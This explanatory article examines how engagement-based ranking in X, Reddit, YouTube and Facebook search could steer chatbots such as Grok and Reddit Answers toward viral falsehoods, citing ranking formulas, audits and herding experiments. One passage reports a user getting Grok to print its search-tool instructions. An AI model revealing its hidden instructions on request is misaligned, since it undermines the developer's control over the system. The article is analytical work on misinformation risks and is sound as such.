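# How engagement-ranked retrieval affects the truth of language models' answers

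## How a chatbot comes to answer from social media posts

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next words. A model's training ends on some date, so it has no information about later events. Many chatbots therefore search for documents after the user asks a question and use the results to write the answer. Some search social media, including Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which can look up posts on X (formerly Twitter), also owned by Musk. X is still extending this search. *X’s Grok bots get analytic search capabilities* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in October that Grok bots can search posts and brand mentions to answer marketers' questions.

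A search over posts has to put them in some order, and platforms already have data on engagement, meaning the likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time each post gets. Engagement ranking orders posts wholly or mainly by the engagement they have received or that the platform predicts they will receive. Some falsehoods get a lot of engagement, so a chatbot that reads the posts with the most engagement first may read them and repeat them to the user. Whether it does depends on the steps between the question and the answer.

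### From the question to the answer

Suppose a user sees a clip of a fireball behind an apartment block and asks, "Did this explosion happen?" If it did, it happened only an hour ago, so the model learned nothing about it in training.

Engineers call the usual design for such questions retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) set out the original form, which has two parts. A retriever takes the question x, gives each passage z in a collection a probability p(z|x), and keeps only the K passages that score highest. A generator then writes the answer y piece by piece, using both the question and a retrieved passage. In the variant that relies on a single passage for the whole answer, the probability of an answer is a sum over those K passages:

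p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

The first factor gives passages that score higher for the question more weight in the answer. Passages outside the top K have no effect. The formula has no term for truth, which can affect the weights only indirectly. The designers trained both parts together, and a retriever trained on correct answers may learn to give higher scores to passages that lead to them.

Current systems usually drop the explicit sum and put the retrieved text straight into the model's context, the text it can read as it writes. They also search more than once, in a loop that *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes. The agent issues a sub-query, and a search service returns a list of documents. A second program, the reranker, orders them and selects a subset, and only that subset enters the agent's context. What the agent reads influences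 its next step, including whether it looks for more evidence. A false post in the first batch can therefore mislead the agent and, if it seems to settle the question, also lead it to stop searching.

xAI's developer guide, *X Search*, describes how Grok retrieves posts and answers from them. The model writes its own query, such as "explosion" and the name of a city, and picks one of four functions. A keyword search returns posts sorted by Latest or by Top, which uses X's own ranking formula. A semantic search finds posts close in meaning to the query, whatever their wording. A user search finds accounts, such as the local fire service's. A thread fetch returns one post with the posts above it and the replies below, where somebody may have pointed out that a video in the post is three years old. The model can call these functions repeatedly. It then reads the posts and answers with citations.

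The model retrieves only a small number of posts. In a sample usage record published by xAI, two searches fetched 44 posts, counting a post twice if both searches returned it. At xAI's price of $5 per thousand posts, those 44 cost 22 cents, and xAI advises developers who want to spend less to have the model fetch less. Thousands of people may have posted about the fireball, but the model answers from a few dozen posts, determined largely by the order of the search results. Video understanding is off by default, so unless developers turn it on, the model judges the explosion by what people wrote about the footage.

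### Why developers want posts

The main attraction of social media posts is speed. In the first minutes after an explosion, no newspaper has an article, and the people who know most are witnesses. When Musk introduced Grok in November 2023, he called its real-time access to X "a massive advantage over other models" (Fortune, 2023).

Musk described a larger plan in emails to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who published them in *Elon Musk’s Plan For AI News* (Big Technology, May 2024). Grok would combine breaking news with people's reactions to it, update each summary as information came in, and let readers learn more by chatting with it. Musk said the goal was "maximally accurate and timely information". Grok would work only from posts, sometimes tens of thousands for one story, and would not use the text of news articles. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said his team wanted Grok to understand the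 news "purely from what is posted on X".

There is a reasonable case for this, since reporters, officials and witnesses all post, and a summary could draw on insiders for details and outsiders for analysis. Kantrowitz also saw a legal motive. Publishers were suing AI companies over the use of their articles, and summarizing commentary instead might lower X's risk of such suits. In February 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) linked the plan to Musk's long-held criticism of traditional news outlets and his claim that X's users "are the media now".

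Posts are most useful before anyone has had time to check them. A model that reads only posts also gets much of its news second-hand. Kantrowitz wrote to Musk because Grok had summarised a Time story without linking to it, and Musk said Grok was working from what people on X said about the story.

Ranking matters less to a summary of tens of thousands of posts than to an answer based on 44. But even the large summaries in X's trending stories tab drew on popular posts, according to CJR, so they too involved a selection.

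### Popular, relevant, credible, true

A post can have any of these properties without the others, and a ranking formula that measures one of them may miss the rest.

Popularity is how widely people like or share a post. It overlaps with engagement, but engagement also counts angry replies and time spent reading, so a post that most people detest can still have high engagement. A post can have both without anyone believing it. In 2024, after the basketball player Klay Thompson had a bad game, users on X joked about his "bricks", a term for badly missed shots. The people who shared the joke understood it and liked it because it was funny. Grok then generated a news summary in which Thompson was accused of a "Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree", according to Gizmodo.

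Relevance is how well an item matches the query, whether or not it is true. For the user with the clip, a post that reads "huge explosion downtown, dozens dead" is highly relevant even if nothing exploded. Credibility is how reliable people believe or rate a source to be, and a credible source can still make a false claim. A fire service's official account is credible, for example, but a post in the first ten minutes may wrongly blame a gas main for a lorry fire.

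*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker) describes a contest in which search systems ranked web pages for health questions, such as whether to put ice on a burn. Assessors judged each page separately for usefulness, the answer it gave and credibility. The organisers had fixed the correct answer beforehand from a source they trusted. For the burn, the answer was no. The organisers ranked incorrect pages below useless ones, and put pages that were useful, wrong and of excellent credibility at the very bottom.

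In practice, credibility ratings are hard to separate completely from judgements of truth. The TREC Health Misinformation Track (2020) told its assessors to judge credibility independently of usefulness, and to record the answer a page gave even if they disagreed with it. But the same guidelines let an assessor's opinion of a page's correctness affect its credibility rating.

The baseline in the 2021 results was BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by the query words it contains. The organisers scored each system on how closely its ranking resembled an ideal ordering of the helpful pages, and then on how closely it resembled an ordering of the harmful ones. BM25 scored 0.122 for helpful pages and 0.144 for harmful ones, but that gap is small and comes from only 32 questions, so it hardly proves that word matching favours bad advice. When one team reordered the BM25 results with a neural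 language model, the helpful score rose to 0.195, but the harmful score also rose, to 0.153. A chatbot that ignored engagement and ranked posts by relevance alone would therefore still retrieve falsehoods, and engagement ranking has to be judged against that imperfect alternative.

### Popularity as a filter for quality

Engineers used the judgement of crowds to sort text long before chatbots searched for posts. In the late 1990s Larry Page and Sergey Brin built Google's search engine around PageRank, which treats a link from one web page to another as a vote. The score of a page p is

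PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A vote from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page that links to many others splits its vote among them. Likes are a cruder signal. They take less effort than a link, and a plain count of them gives every voter the same weight.

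Social media votes came to influence language models through the selection of training data. In 2019 Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They wanted a large and varied collection of web text, but much of what they found in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was unintelligible, and filtering it by hand would have been too expensive. They relied on Reddit's users instead, taking every outbound link that had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's score of votes for and against. That gave them 45 million links and, after cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents.

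*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, describes karma as a heuristic sign that other Reddit users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". A link could therefore earn karma whether or not it was accurate. Later descriptions were less careful. For example, the web page for EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*, a dataset built in a similar way, calls the minimum score of 3 "a proxy for quality".

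Later datasets kept this heuristic. *Dolma* (2024), an open training corpus, drops Reddit comments with fewer than 3 votes and cites the GPT-2 dataset as a precedent, though its stated reasons are that low-scoring comments tend to be deep in a thread or to provoke emotional exchanges. *DataComp-LM* (2024) went further and trained a classifier to recognise good text. Half of its 200,000 positive examples paired questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations with the highest-karma answers. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still describes that classifier as an existing method of scoring data.

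Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether a filter of this kind can tell reliable news from unreliable news. They rebuilt the quality filter used for GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, training it to prefer text resembling Wikipedia, books and a copy of the Reddit-selected pages. They then scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated high for factuality and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With so many articles, the test would have detected even a fairly small difference, so the filter barely distinguished reliable outlets from unreliable ones. The result does not isolate the effect of karma, because karma had selected only a third of the filter's positive examples and the filter scored articles by their wording, not their votes.

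The same researchers found that the most common sources in the open copy of the GPT-2 dataset were the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times, which is evidence in favor of filtering by Reddit votes. The threshold of 3 karma is low, so it removes spam and pages that nobody cared for but keeps whatever a few people thought worth a click. Engagement ranking uses the same kind of signal to put the most viral item first. A bad post also matters more when it is one of 44 that the model reads before it answers than a bad page does among 8 million in its training data.

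### The argument in steps

The worry about chatbots that search social media can now take a more exact form:

1. Engagement helps decide which posts a chatbot retrieves.
2. Among the posts that match a query, false ones get more engagement than true ones.
3. Language models repeat what they retrieve.

Therefore the chatbot's answers lean towards viral falsehoods.

"Lean" means that the chatbot gives more false answers than it would if it ranked the same posts some other way. Most of its answers can still be right.

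Each premise can be partly true. Grok's keyword search offers Latest as well as Top, and some evidence suggests that popularity does not determine what Grok cites. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism asked Grok-2 about the then-upcoming German elections. According to CJR's summary, most of the sources were official websites or mainstream news outlets, and Adami could find no pattern among the posts, some of which were popular and some not. Citations are only a partial guide to what a model has read, since it may read posts that it does not cite.

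The second premise concerns only posts that match a query, so it is narrower than the familiar claim that lies travel faster than truth. Even if false posts draw more reposts than true ones across a platform, the fire service's denial could still be the most reposted post about the explosion. As for the third premise, a model may repeat a claim as fact, attribute it to the person who posted it, or reject it because other posts or its training contradict it.

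An example with invented numbers shows how much that last step matters. Suppose 10 per cent of the posts matching the explosion query are false, and the ranking makes a false post twice as likely as a true one to reach the context. The false share of the context is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 per cent. A model that takes its answer from one retrieved post at random will be wrong 18 per cent of the time instead of 10. A model that reads ten posts and gives the answer found in more than half of them will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, with or without the skewed ranking, provided that the posts err independently of one another. If most of the ten repeat the same viral clip, their errors are not independent, and the majority answer is no longer so reliable.

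## How engagement decides which posts the model reads

The first premise is easiest to test on Grok, because X and xAI have each published part of how its search works. Grok also relies heavily on posts. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations that chatbot users shared, Grok cited X far more than any other site.

### What Grok asks for

Engagement can affect which posts the model reads through keyword search, which sorts posts by Top or Latest. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to print the full instructions for its search tool, and the programmer Simon Willison published the reply in *Prompt* (simonw, 2025). According to those instructions, a keyword search returns 10 posts by default and sorts them by Top unless the model selects Latest. The reply is probably genuine because its function names match those in xAI's guide of October 2026, though models sometimes make up their own instructions.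 The defaults may have changed since.

The instructions also list operators, short codes that narrow a search. For example, min_faves:10 keeps only posts with at least ten likes, and similar codes set a minimum for reposts or replies. The one example query in the instructions, for pictures of cute puppies or kittens, includes min_faves:10. The filter does little harm there, but in a search about an explosion an hour ago, it could remove a post by a neighbour with 40 followers who saw it happen.

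Grok writes such operators itself. In one case that Willison reported in July 2025, it searched Musk's account for posts that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. That query filtered posts by author and set no minimum number of likes. How much engagement affects the results therefore depends on the query the model writes. Developers who use Grok through xAI's API can see which functions it called for each answer, so they could count how often it relies on keyword search. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

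### X's formula for Top

X tells users that Top search results show the most relevant posts. X's *Search result FAQs* define relevance partly by a post's popularity, such as how many people are replying to it or reposting it.

X's *Search Recommendations*, a longer account with a section from its engineers, describes the process. The system first collects about 500 candidate posts for a query, most of them apparently from an index called Earlybird. It removes posts from accounts that the user has blocked and posts that it classes as unhealthy. Three machine-learning models then score each remaining post, and X combines the scores:

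score = 1 × engagement + 0.5 × health + 0.031 × relevance

The user gets the 50 posts with the highest totals, from highest to lowest. If Grok's searches work the same way and still return 10 posts by default, the model reads about 2 per cent of the candidates.

The engagement score gives likes, replies, reposts and quotes a weight of 1.0 each, clicks on a photo 0.5, and long viewing 0.1, so an angry reply counts as much as a like. X does not explain whether the weights apply to what people have already done or to what the system predicts the searcher will do. It says it trains its models to optimise engagement and uses clicks on search results as training data, so prediction probably plays some part. The score also depends on information about the author, whether the topic is trending, and whether the post has a photo or video. Counting photos and videos may favour the clip of the fireball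 over a plain-text denial from the fire service.

The health score is based on spam reports, blocks, breaches of X's rules and spam-like content. The relevance score measures how well a post matches the query, but it also uses the post's age, the author's network and a "post social score", so it may partly reflect popularity.

Suppose that all three scores run from 0 to 1, and that a correction and a viral false post compete for a place:

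| Post | Engagement | Health | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| Viral false post | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.17 |

The false post ranks well above the correction, although the correction has a higher health score and is more relevant to the question. Raising relevance from 0 to 1 adds only 0.031 to a post's total. Health has a larger effect, but even if user reports reduced the false post's health score to zero, its total would still be 0.82, higher than the correction's. To match the false post's total in the table, the correction would need an engagement score of about 0.69.

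These numbers assume a scale for each score, and X's account gives none. The weight of 0.031 could be small because relevance scores are large. BM25 and similar keyword scores often run well above 1. If relevance ran from 0 to 50 and the other two scores stayed the same, the correction's relevance would be 45 and the false post's 25. The correction would then win by 2.05 to 1.93. We therefore cannot tell from the published weights alone whether engagement dominates.

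The search also removes most posts about other subjects before the formula ranks the rest, so a low weight for relevance does not fill the results with off-topic posts. But the correction and the false post are both about the explosion, so both remain, and the formula determines their order.

None of the health signals that X lists measures whether a post is true. The health score gives some protection against falsehoods that spam accounts spread, but much less against a well-known commentator with a clean record who shares the wrong video in good faith.

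It is also uncertain whether Grok's Top uses this ranker. xAI uses X's names for the two sort orders and says that keyword search accepts X's advanced operators, which makes a shared system likely. But xAI does not explain in its guide how Top works, and X does not mention Grok in its account of the formula. On its public code page, xAI lists the algorithm for X's For You feed, which recommends posts without a search, but no code for search. X also personalises Top, partly by the user's location and interests, and it is unclear whose interests would count when the searcher is a program.

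*Quantifying Search Bias* (2017) gives some outside evidence about Top. It measured the political leaning of Twitter's top results for searches about American presidential candidates and debates, and compared those results with similar ones sorted only by retweets and only by favourites (an older name for likes). Popularity could explain a large part of the leaning. For some searches, including those for the candidates John Kasich and Martin O'Malley, Twitter's order differed enough from both popularity orders that other factors probably mattered too. This is consistent with a formula in which engagement is one important factor among several. The evidence is limited, however, because the study measured political leaning and Twitter may have changed its ranker since then.

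### Ways round Top

Grok can avoid the ranking formula by choosing Latest. X says Latest returns matching posts newest first and removes only those from spam, protected, deactivated and similar accounts. If the fire service denied the explosion two minutes ago, its post would be near the top even with no likes. But Latest has almost no filter for quality. During an emergency, the ten newest posts may all come from people who have just seen the same clip and are asking what happened. A viral falsehood can fill Latest this way because people keep writing new posts about it.

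Semantic search looks less exposed to engagement. In the July 2025 instructions, it has a minimum relevance score, 0.18 by default, and no setting for likes or reposts. xAI describes it simply as search by meaning. Neither description rules out that it also uses popularity internally. Even if it doesn't, it can still return a false post that matches the question well.

The thread function could help Grok find corrections to a false viral post. A post that thousands of people have seen is more likely to have a reply from somebody who recognises the old footage. If Grok finds the post through Top and then fetches its thread, engagement will have led it to both the falsehood and the correction. This works only if Grok decides to open the thread and the posts returned include that reply.

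Developers have the blunter option of limiting keyword and semantic searches to as many as 20 accounts, or excluding as many as 20. For a question about a fire, limiting the search to local emergency services would exclude the viral clip unless one of them had posted it, but it would also exclude posts from witnesses.

### Minimum likes and views

For a while xAI apparently let developers set engagement thresholds directly. According to its *Release Notes*, xAI released a service called Live Search to developers on May 20, 2025. The notes do not describe the service's settings, but other companies' documentation does. LangChain's *Interface XAIResponsesSearchSourceX*, part of the manual for a library for connecting programs to language models, lists optional fields for minimum favourites and minimum views in searches of X. ATXP, which sold access to Live Search as a tool for AI agents, gave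 an example search for posts about the company Stripe with at least 100 likes.

A minimum number of likes can do more damage than a ranking. Under X's formula, a post with few likes can partly compensate with its health score, but a minimum of 100 excludes a witness's post with 99 likes, however good the post is otherwise. A developer might still want a minimum, for instance to track which complaints about a product have caught on. For breaking news, though, it removes posts that haven't had time to collect likes, including early corrections.

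xAI released the replacement tools, including the present X Search, on October 15, 2025. A user of the automation service Make later got an error saying that Live Search was deprecated, and in the resulting discussion, *X.ai Node Integration Error*, another user dated the shutdown to January 12. The new guide lists filters for accounts and dates but none for likes or views.

The model can still write these thresholds into a keyword search. ATXP's *X Live Search* now runs on the new tools and still suggests asking for "popular tweets about AI from the last week with at least 100 likes". With Live Search, a developer could set a fixed threshold for every question. Now Grok can add one or leave it out each time, and may well add one when a user asks for popular posts.

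### Votes and Reddit Answers

The best measurements come from Reddit, where users vote posts and comments up or down, and the score is upvotes minus downvotes. Reddit's AI search, Reddit Answers, runs on Google's Gemini model, according to CJR. It retrieves posts from across the site, picks comments from their threads and writes a single answer.

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, asked Reddit Answers 10,000 questions three times each and collected the threads behind the answers, along with their 14.68 million comments. They had a language model write each question from a real post in one of 20 communities that give advice or support on subjects such as money, health and marriage. So for every question they knew of at least one post about the same thing and could check whether Reddit Answers found it.

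It found the post for 36 per cent of the questions from large communities and 43 per cent of those from small ones. Posts with higher scores were easier to find. The researchers' estimates imply that a post with ten times the score of another had about 64 per cent higher odds of retrieval in the large communities and about 42 per cent higher odds in the small ones. A post was also much more likely to be found if it was clearly the best match in its community.

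Votes also predicted which comments Reddit Answers used. Goyal and colleagues compared comments within the same thread, so a popular topic or a large community could not explain the difference. An increase of one standard deviation in a comment's score rank multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88, more than the same increase in any other measure they tried. The median selected comment scored higher than 91 per cent of the comments in its thread, compared with 45 per cent for the median unselected comment. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1 per cent of all comments but 0.53 per cent of the selected ones.

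This does not prove that Reddit Answers uses vote counts. Users may vote for comments that answer the question well, and a system that selected only for answer quality would then pick many of the same comments. Early comments also collect more votes, and the selected comments typically appeared 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. The researchers tried to account for other explanations by repeating the analysis with only direct replies to the post, and by estimating how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the result. The link with votes held in both checks. An experiment that changed only the votes would be more convincing, but outsiders cannot easily run one.

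Reddit Answers almost never used comments that moderators had pinned to the top of a thread or marked as official, which suggests that votes are not the only factor in selection. Moderators sometimes use such comments to warn readers about a misleading post, so a system that leaves them out may miss a correction even when it is the first thing a human reader would see.

The audit also measured how much the retrieved posts affect the answer. For questions from the large communities, two runs of the same question that retrieved identical posts gave nearly identical answers 90 per cent of the time. When the posts differed at all, the answers were nearly identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. So if votes change what Reddit Answers retrieves, they very probably change what it writes. The audit did not test whether votes make the answers less accurate, and many of the questions, such as how to handle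 an argument with a spouse, have no single correct answer.

### Other chatbots and Reddit

Data from general-purpose chatbots, however, seem at first to show that engagement has little effect on which posts they use. Semrush, which sells search marketing tools, collected 248,000 Reddit posts that ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode had cited or mentioned. In *We Analyzed 248K Reddit Posts*, Loktionova (2025) reports that 80 per cent of them had fewer than 20 upvotes and that the median was between 5 and 8, depending on the chatbot. Loktionova concludes that engagement does not determine visibility.

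The figures show that a post need not go viral for a chatbot to cite it. But Semrush did not compare the cited posts with uncited ones, and most Reddit posts get hardly any votes. *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (Poudel and Weninger, 2024) found a median score of 1 in a nearly complete set of 36 million Reddit posts from January 2023. The true median may be somewhat higher, because the data did not include votes cast after collection. Even so, a median of 5 to 8 could well be above average for Reddit. Citations also leave out posts that a chatbot reads without naming them, and Search Engine Journal describes data from the marketing company Ahrefs that suggest Reddit can influence ChatGPT's answers in this way.

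Poudel and Weninger tested whether researchers could use Google in place of direct access to social media data. They searched Google for 1,000 keywords, restricted to Reddit, and found that the posts it returned had a median score of 21. Within the results, though, a post's score had almost no relation to its position. Popularity seemed to help a post get into the results but not to affect its rank there. On Twitter they looked at followers instead of likes and found the same pattern. The median account in the results had about 21,500 followers, compared with 873 in their full set of posts about COVID-19.

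A chatbot that searches the web through an engine like Google could inherit this preference even if it never receives vote counts, though this is an inference. The cause of the preference is also uncertain. Google may use votes, or popular threads may attract more links. Reddit has licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI, according to CJR, but a company with access to Reddit's data does not necessarily rank posts by votes. The effect may be small for a chatbot that seldom retrieves Reddit posts. When Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of their questions to two OpenAI models, only 0.4 per cent of the citations were to Reddit.

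### YouTube and Facebook

YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook, both confirm that engagement affects their search results. YouTube ranks videos by relevance, engagement and quality, where quality includes signs that a channel has expertise and authority on the topic. If people who search for "explosion" watch one video for a long time, YouTube treats that as evidence that the video is relevant to the query. Watch time for a particular query is a more specific signal than total likes, but a dramatic fake can also hold people's attention very well.

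*On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) found a similar pattern by repeating the same searches many times through YouTube's interface for programmers and counting how often each video came back. Videos with more likes came back more often, as did shorter ones. Views and comments also predicted how often a video came back, but only when the analysis left out likes, which suggests that all three partly measured the same popularity. As with Reddit Answers, the study observed an association and did not test whether changing the number of likes would change the results.

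To rank search results, Facebook uses estimates of how likely each user is to click, like or comment on them, according to Meta's *Facebook Search AI system*, updated in April 2026. The main signals for a post include its number of likes, how often people click on it, its age, its language and whether the query seems to be about news. Meta then applies what it calls integrity processes and puts the results in order. It publishes no weights, so even the rough calculation that X's formula allows is impossible for Facebook.

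Neither company's account mentions chatbots. These search systems would be a natural choice for Google's Gemini and Meta's assistant, Meta AI, and if the chatbots use them, engagement partly determines what they retrieve. The chatbots could instead use separate search systems that ignore likes and viewing time, as Grok's semantic search may do.

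## What likes and reposts can show about a claim

Engagement ranking would improve a chatbot's answers if popular posts were more often true than others, and there is a reasonable case that they are. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. A queue outside the door is a good sign, because the people in it probably know more between them than the newcomer does. Posts about an explosion could work the same way. People who live nearby know whether they heard a bang and whether the building in a clip is on their street. If they share the posts that fit what they know and ignore the rest, the number of shares contains information that no single post has.

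### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave this idea a mathematical form in 1785. In his theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it, a group chooses between two answers by majority vote. Suppose that one answer is correct, that the number of voters n is odd, and that each voter is right with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is

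P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

| Voters | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A single witness who is right 60 per cent of the time is not much help, but a majority of 101 such witnesses is almost always right. This requires each witness to be right more than half the time. Below that, adding witnesses makes the majority less likely to be right, as the last column shows.

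The voters must also judge independently, so that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. If they all judge only from the same clip, and one clip in ten misleads most people who watch it, a large crowd will be wrong about one time in ten, whether it has a thousand members or a million.

It is hard to satisfy both conditions at once. Dietrich (2008) argued that no single interpretation of the probabilities in the theorem justifies both, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, described a fundamental tension between them. With the clip, for example, we could restore independence by considering only cases in which everybody has seen it, because their shared evidence is then fixed and only their separate judgements vary. But if the clip is misleading, each person is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger crowd is even more likely to be wrong.

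### Why a like is a poor vote

Condorcet's jurors all answer the same question, but people may like a post for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. The users who shared the joke about Klay Thompson's bricks, for example, were not judging whether he had vandalised anything. Asking people to rate a post's accuracy would come closer to the vote Condorcet described.

A like count also leaves out the people who disagree. Someone who doubts the fireball clip and scrolls on doesn't lower its likes. A post with 1,000 likes may have had 2,000 viewers or 2 million, and the two cases deserve very different amounts of trust. Reddit's downvotes solve part of this problem, although users can also downvote a true post because it annoys them.

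Replies are even harder to interpret. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked the users about their values, used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, and recorded what the users did on X over the next 24 hours. People tended to repost and like posts that fitted their own values. The average correlation for reposts was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans, and for likes it was 0.25 and 0.22. For replies it was close to zero in both groups, and slightly negative among Democrats. These estimates are rough because they come from only 961 actions by 149 people, but they fit the idea that people often reply to argue.

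X's formula for Top results counts a reply as much as a like, and its For You feed gives replies more weight. According to Epstein and colleagues, X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

In this study, likes and reposts were better evidence than replies, but only of what people value. People can repost a false story because it expresses their values. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* linked engagement to hostility towards political opponents. Such hostility is another reason to share a post without checking it, but the evidence is correlational, so it does not establish that the hostility caused the engagement.

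### Earlier votes influence later ones

On most platforms, people see how many likes and reposts a post has before they add their own. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested the effect of seeing such counts in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a music website with 48 songs by unknown bands and randomly divided 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, into nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight, called "worlds", also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so the researchers could compare how the same songs' popularity developed in eight separate runs.

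The eight charts differed from each other more than random halves of the independent group did, so downloads did not reflect only the songs' appeal. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads in every world than they did in the independent group. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

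Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then with them sorted by downloads, much as engagement ranking would sort them. Sorting made the results more unequal and less predictable. This comparison is a little less secure than the rest of the study because the second run attracted a different audience. They reported that 74 per cent of participants in the second run were female, compared with 36 per cent in the first, though they doubted that this affected the findings much.

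The counts seem to have mainly directed people's attention. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data, separating the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it, and found that social influence affected only the decision to listen. That is mildly encouraging, since people apparently still judged the song for themselves once they heard it. But listening to a song is enough to judge whether you like it, whereas most people can't tell from watching a clip of a fireball when it was filmed.

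False popularity counts can also become accurate. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a similar experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the songs' real popularity so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), ran a comparable experiment on a real website, a news forum similar to Reddit. Over five months they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no vote when it was posted. The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32 per cent more likely to rate it positively, according to MIT News, and these comments ended with scores 25 per cent higher on average. The fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because enough users corrected them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*,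 adds that the fake upvotes did not seem to attract a friendlier set of voters, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

The herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. A question about an explosion might well fall under general news, where users seem to have been harder to sway. The experiment also tested only one extra vote on a new comment, and one more like would presumably do very little on a post that already has 10,000.

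Some reliance on popularity can still be useful. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) simulated users choosing among 1,000 items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. With probability β, a user chose by popularity, picking the item at rank r with probability proportional to r^(−α). Otherwise, the user picked an item with probability proportional to its quality. When α is large, users choosing by popularity rarely look below the first few items.

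When users chose only by quality, the average quality of their choices was about 0.67. When they chose only by popularity, it was 0.5, no better than picking at random. At an α of about 1, quality was highest when users made about 30 per cent of their choices by popularity and the rest by quality. Users in that range looked far enough down the list to discover good items and could then direct others to them. When they explored much more widely, or looked at little beyond the top few items, relying on popularity generally lowered quality.

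In the model, quality means what people would choose if they could not see the counts. For posts, quality in this sense matches truth only if people prefer true posts to false ones.

### Bought engagement

Some likes and reposts come from fake accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, by Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, reports what happened when the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought fake engagement on seven platforms, including X, Facebook and YouTube, between September and November 2025. According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, the centre paid about 252 euros for more than 100,000 fake likes, comments and other interactions from over 30,000 accounts. Four weeks later, most of the platforms had left the majority of the fake accounts and their engagement in place. The Russian network VKontakte did best,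 removing 96 per cent of the fake accounts.

That works out to about a quarter of a cent per interaction. The average covers several platforms and types of engagement, so a like on X may cost more or less. At the average price, the 100 likes in ATXP's example search would cost about 25 cents. If the fake likes also attract real ones, as they did in the upvote experiment, the post will end up with more likes than the buyer paid for.

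The share of engagement that comes from organised campaigns is less certain. In its *Virtual Manipulation Brief 2025* (2025), the same NATO centre estimates that about 7.9 per cent of the interactions it tracked showed statistical signs of coordination. The centre was studying influence operations against NATO, Ukraine, the European Union and the United States, where coordination is probably more common than in posts about everyday topics. Real supporters of a cause also coordinate, so the figure does not measure fake accounts alone.

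### When popularity counts against a claim

These defects make engagement weaker evidence that a claim is true, without making it evidence that the claim is false. If people liked posts for reasons unrelated to accuracy, popular posts would be false as often as unpopular ones. Ranking by engagement would then be useless as a filter, but it would not increase the share of falsehoods in what the chatbot reads. That share would rise only if false posts were more likely than true ones to reach the top.

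The likelihood ratio expresses this condition:

LR = P(top | false) / P(top | true)

What popularity shows about a claim depends on a ratio, the chance that a false post reaches the top of the ranking divided by the chance that a true post does. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a top post is false equal the odds that a randomly chosen matching post is false, multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, popularity is not evidence either way. Popularity is evidence for the claim if the ratio is below 1 and against it if the ratio is above 1.

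Suppose that 1,000 posts match a query, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. If 1 per cent of the true posts and 3 per cent of the false ones reach the top, the chatbot finds nine true posts and three false ones there. False posts are three times as likely as true ones to be at the top (a likelihood ratio of 3), so their share rises from 10 per cent of all matching posts to 25 per cent of the top posts. Most of the top posts are still true, and 97 of the 100 false posts are not among them.

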